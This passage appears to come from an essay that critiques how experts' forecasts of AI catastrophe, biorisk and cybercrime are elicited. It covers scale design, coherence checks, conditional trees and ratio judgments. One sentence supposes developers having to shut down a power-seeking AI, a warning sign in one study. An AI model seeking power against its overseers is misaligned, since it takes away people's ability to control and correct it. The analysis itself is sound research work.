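People tend to drift toward giving each listed option an equal share, which here is 20% for "catastrophic". If experts gave a weight of one quarter to equal shares and the rest to their own estimates, they would report a 5% chance of catastrophe even for a risk that they thought had no chance of causing one.

The experts also answered for a scenario in which organisations and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks. The average probability of catastrophe was still at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content. One hypothesis is that the experts tended to spread their points evenly across the levels. They may instead believe these figures, or a few very high answers may have raised the averages. The individual answers would help test the hypothesis, since if it is right, many experts should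 have put at least a few points on every level.

A direct test would split "catastrophic" into two levels for a random half of the experts, one for 1 to 10 million deaths and one for anything worse. If these experts gave the two levels together more points than the other half gave the single level, the number of levels would be affecting the answers.

The financial part of the scale may also have caused problems. "Severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so an expert who expects a loss of $50 billion has no correct level to choose. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. One year of losses at that rate falls in the gap, but five years would exceed $100 billion.

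Equal shares would also distort comparisons between the two scenarios. With pragmatic measures, the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, a reduction of 44%. If five points of each figure came from equal shares, the measures would have cut the risk by 58%. The direction of the change is more reliable, since average severity fell for every risk. The size of the change also depends on which measures each expert had in mind, because the survey described them in only one sentence to avoid anchoring people on particular numbers.

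### Risk with and without an AI capability

More specific conditions make it easier to check whether answers are consistent. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test by early 2026.

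These answers can be coherent only if the experts thought that the condition was unlikely to be met. If c is the probability of AI reaching that level in time, the rules of probability require

overall risk = c × (risk if it does) + (1 − c) × (risk if it doesn't).

With an overall risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% if AI reaches the level, each value of c implies a different risk if it doesn't:

| Probability that AI reaches the level in time | Implied risk if it doesn't |
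|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 20% | 0% |
| 30% | −0.21% (impossible) |

Anyone who gave both median answers and put c above 20% would be incoherent. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this well until after 2030, so the medians pass the test comfortably. An individual expert's answers could still contradict each other, so a proper check would apply the formula to each expert.

AI then reached that level much sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists in April 2025. An expert who accepted that result and had learned nothing else important should have raised their estimate from 0.3% toward 1.5%.

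A later survey gives some idea of whether people did. Some time after August 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely an outbreak was in 2028. The median was still 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader, since $1 trillion in damage would also count. This was a different panel, and its members may not have known about o3's result or may have doubted that a written test is a good measure of laboratory skill. But people may also overestimate how much news would change their minds when asked to imagine it.

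Parry and colleagues observed some of these changes directly by surveying forecasters before and after a trial of AI's usefulness in the laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks related to making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with access to mid-2025 AI models completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecasts had been 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. When 65 of the forecasters answered again, 26 lowered their probability of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

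The forecasters also gave estimates for different possible results of a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. If someone does repeat the trial, researchers can check whether the forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. That would test one part of their judgment without waiting for an epidemic, but it wouldn't test whether their estimates of the risk are accurate.

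Researchers can also tell experts the risk without AI and ask them to estimate the risk with it. *Scalable Delphi* describes a study in which cybersecurity experts were told that attackers have a 25% chance of developing working malware without AI. They then estimated the chance for attackers whose AI could solve a given hacking task but nothing harder. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that human experts' estimates rose steadily with the difficulty of the task, as they should if more capable AI helps attackers more.

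The reference event has a probability of 25%, so no expert can say that AI makes success more than four times as likely without putting the probability above 100%. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the human estimates for one task, "Unbreakable", were between 30% and 39%, or 1.2 to 1.6 times the 25% starting figure. Giving some experts a starting figure of 5% would show whether they keep to these ratios or just add a few percentage points to whatever number they see.

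### Slow and rapid AI progress

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave was the May and June 2026 survey that used scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

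The median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, which is 52% more. The FBI's figure for 2031 will show how accurate the prediction was for the scenario closest to what happened, but it can't confirm the 52% difference because nobody will observe losses in the other scenario.

For catastrophes that AI directly causes and that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the Forecasting Research Institute gives these expert medians:

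| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute also asked for the probability of such a catastrophe from any cause and calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent. This avoids the problem of dividing one group median by another. The median share for this century was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

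The medians are consistent with a view that faster AI progress raises the risk from AI and hardly changes the risk from other causes. With rapid progress, the median for all causes was 15%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for causes other than AI. With slow progress, a 2% risk from AI that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5 points. The institute didn't ask for AI's share directly, so we don't know whether experts' direct estimates of that share would match the ratios of their percentages.

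To get an overall probability of catastrophe from such answers, researchers also need the probability of each scenario. The panel's first wave included a question about similar scenarios, but it didn't measure their probability.

### A vote share published as a probability

The institute's survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that "rapid" best matched the progress of AI. In November 2025 the institute mistakenly reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

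The difference matters because people with very different beliefs can predict the same vote. The three experts below all expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The last column shows the overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, assuming a risk of 10% with rapid progress and, for simplicity, 2% otherwise.

| | Probability of rapid progress | Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Expected vote | Overall risk |
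|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who trusts the panel completely | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% | 3.8% |
| Expert who thinks the panel is easily impressed | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% | 2.4% |
| Expert who thinks the panel is hard to impress | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% | 5.2% |

The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but it can count the panel's votes and reward those who predicted them accurately. An indirect question like this measures what people expect the panel to say, which is their own view only if they think the panel will be unanimous and right.

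At least one respondent said afterwards that he had misread the question, so even the corrected figure may mix experts' own probabilities with their predictions of the vote. The question, including its descriptions of the scenarios, was three and a half pages long, so other respondents probably misread it too. Asking each expert for both numbers would make the confusion easier to spot.

The wording "best matched" is a further complication, because one of the three scenarios must be the best match even if it fits badly. An expert who expects AI progress to stall would predict many votes for "slow", even though that scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher.

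The same month, one of the panel's researchers wrote that the panel included tests of how framing and the survey environment affect answers, and that the institute would share more about them. The institute's published highlights from the ninth wave do not include their results.

### Conditional trees

Conditional questions can also help identify which earlier events would be most informative about a later catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would substantially change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how their probability of extinction would change if the event did or didn't happen.

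This let the researchers calculate how much the answer to each question should change a forecaster's estimate on average. A question about a very alarming event scores low if the event is almost certain not to happen, because learning that it didn't happen changes the estimate little. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, though only eight people supplied the forecasts.

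McCaslin and colleagues reported experts' probabilities of extinction with and without certain warning signs, such as developers having to shut down an AI that seeks power. The experts had answered different sets of questions, so a simple average of their probabilities would have reflected who was asked about each sign as well as the sign's effect. The researchers calculated how many times as probable each expert thought extinction would be after the warning sign, averaged these factors, and multiplied the result by the whole group's average probability of 17%.

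This uses relative judgments to solve a real problem, but it can go badly wrong when experts start from different levels. Suppose there are only two experts:

| | Probability of extinction | Factor if the event happens | Probability if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| Second expert | 33% | 1 | 33% |
| Average | 17% | 5.5 | 21.5% |

Multiplying the average probability by the average factor gives 93.5%, but the experts' own answers average 21.5%. The first expert's factor of 10 has a large effect only because it is applied to an average probability that comes mostly from the second expert. McCaslin and colleagues caution that average relative changes can suggest a different conclusion from their other measure. The real experts may have differed much less than these two, but the example shows that combining ratios and levels from different people can produce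 a number that neither of them believes.

The coherence formula from the biorisk study provides a partial check. If the calculated probabilities were 34% with an event and 13.6% without it, a group average of 17% would require the event to have a probability of one in six. If the experts gave the event a very different probability, the numbers would be inconsistent.

### Ratio judgments of research and grants

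The most direct experiments with ratio judgments in this field concern the value of research rather than the probability of catastrophe. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* argues that asking how much better one item is than another is more concrete than asking what a single item is worth.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers connected to effective altruism to compare 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers used an app that showed them two works at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs so that circular rankings were impossible.

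The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders, but an individual researcher's ratios were often inconsistent with each other. In one researcher's answers, neighbouring works differed in value by factors of 2, 100 and 2, which makes the top work 400 times as valuable as the bottom one. When he compared those two directly, he gave a ratio of 33. Another researcher had tried hard to be consistent and mostly was, but two sets of comparisons linking the same pair of works still gave ratios of 10 and 50,000.

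The researchers also disagreed about how widely value varies. One judged the most valuable work to be worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, and another about 4 trillion times. They had spent only an hour or two on the task, and Sempere thinks more time would have improved their answers. But they work with numerical estimates, so being comfortable with numbers is evidently not enough to make ratios coherent.

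Later that year, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere tried two formats on the same people. Six researchers judged nine grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. They compared grants in pairs with the app, and most of them also placed the grants in a tree. Each category in the tree had a reference grant, and a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano served as a common reference. The researchers gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true ratio. For many grants, one person's ranges from the two formats didn't overlap.

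After an hour of discussion, different participants' ranges mostly overlapped. This is limited evidence of agreement because some ranges were very wide, including one from 0.1 to 1,000. By then, participants were also dividing about 100 units of value among the grants, which some found less painful than comparing pairs. The increase in overlap may have come partly from this new format or from participants deferring to one another.

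The tree still needed an anchor to give absolute values. One participant supplied it at the top by guessing that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%, and every grant's estimated effect on that risk depends on this guess.

Sempere came to prefer direct estimates for important decisions because they set out each step, which makes them easier to challenge. For example, he estimated how much one research centre reduces existential risk by multiplying a 12% chance of advanced AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it is built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, and a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well. He got 0.081% instead of 0.16% because he mistakenly multiplied by the original 50% as well. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, the estimate became 0.52%. The direct estimate was not very stable either, but a reader can find the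 mistake in it, which would be much harder if he had only judged that one grant is worth three times as much as another.

These experiments are only a partial guide to how experts would judge ratios of probabilities. Value has no agreed unit, and some participants were unsure what it was supposed to include. It can also be negative. Several participants thought that some grants might have done harm, and the geometric means Sempere was using to combine answers don't work with negative values. Probabilities can't be negative or exceed 100%, and a question about deaths by a certain date can be much more precise than one about the value of a paper, so experts might well be more consistent about probabilities. But the participants were judging papers and grants that already existed, whereas anyone comparing AI catastrophe with nuclear war has to judge two events that haven't happened.
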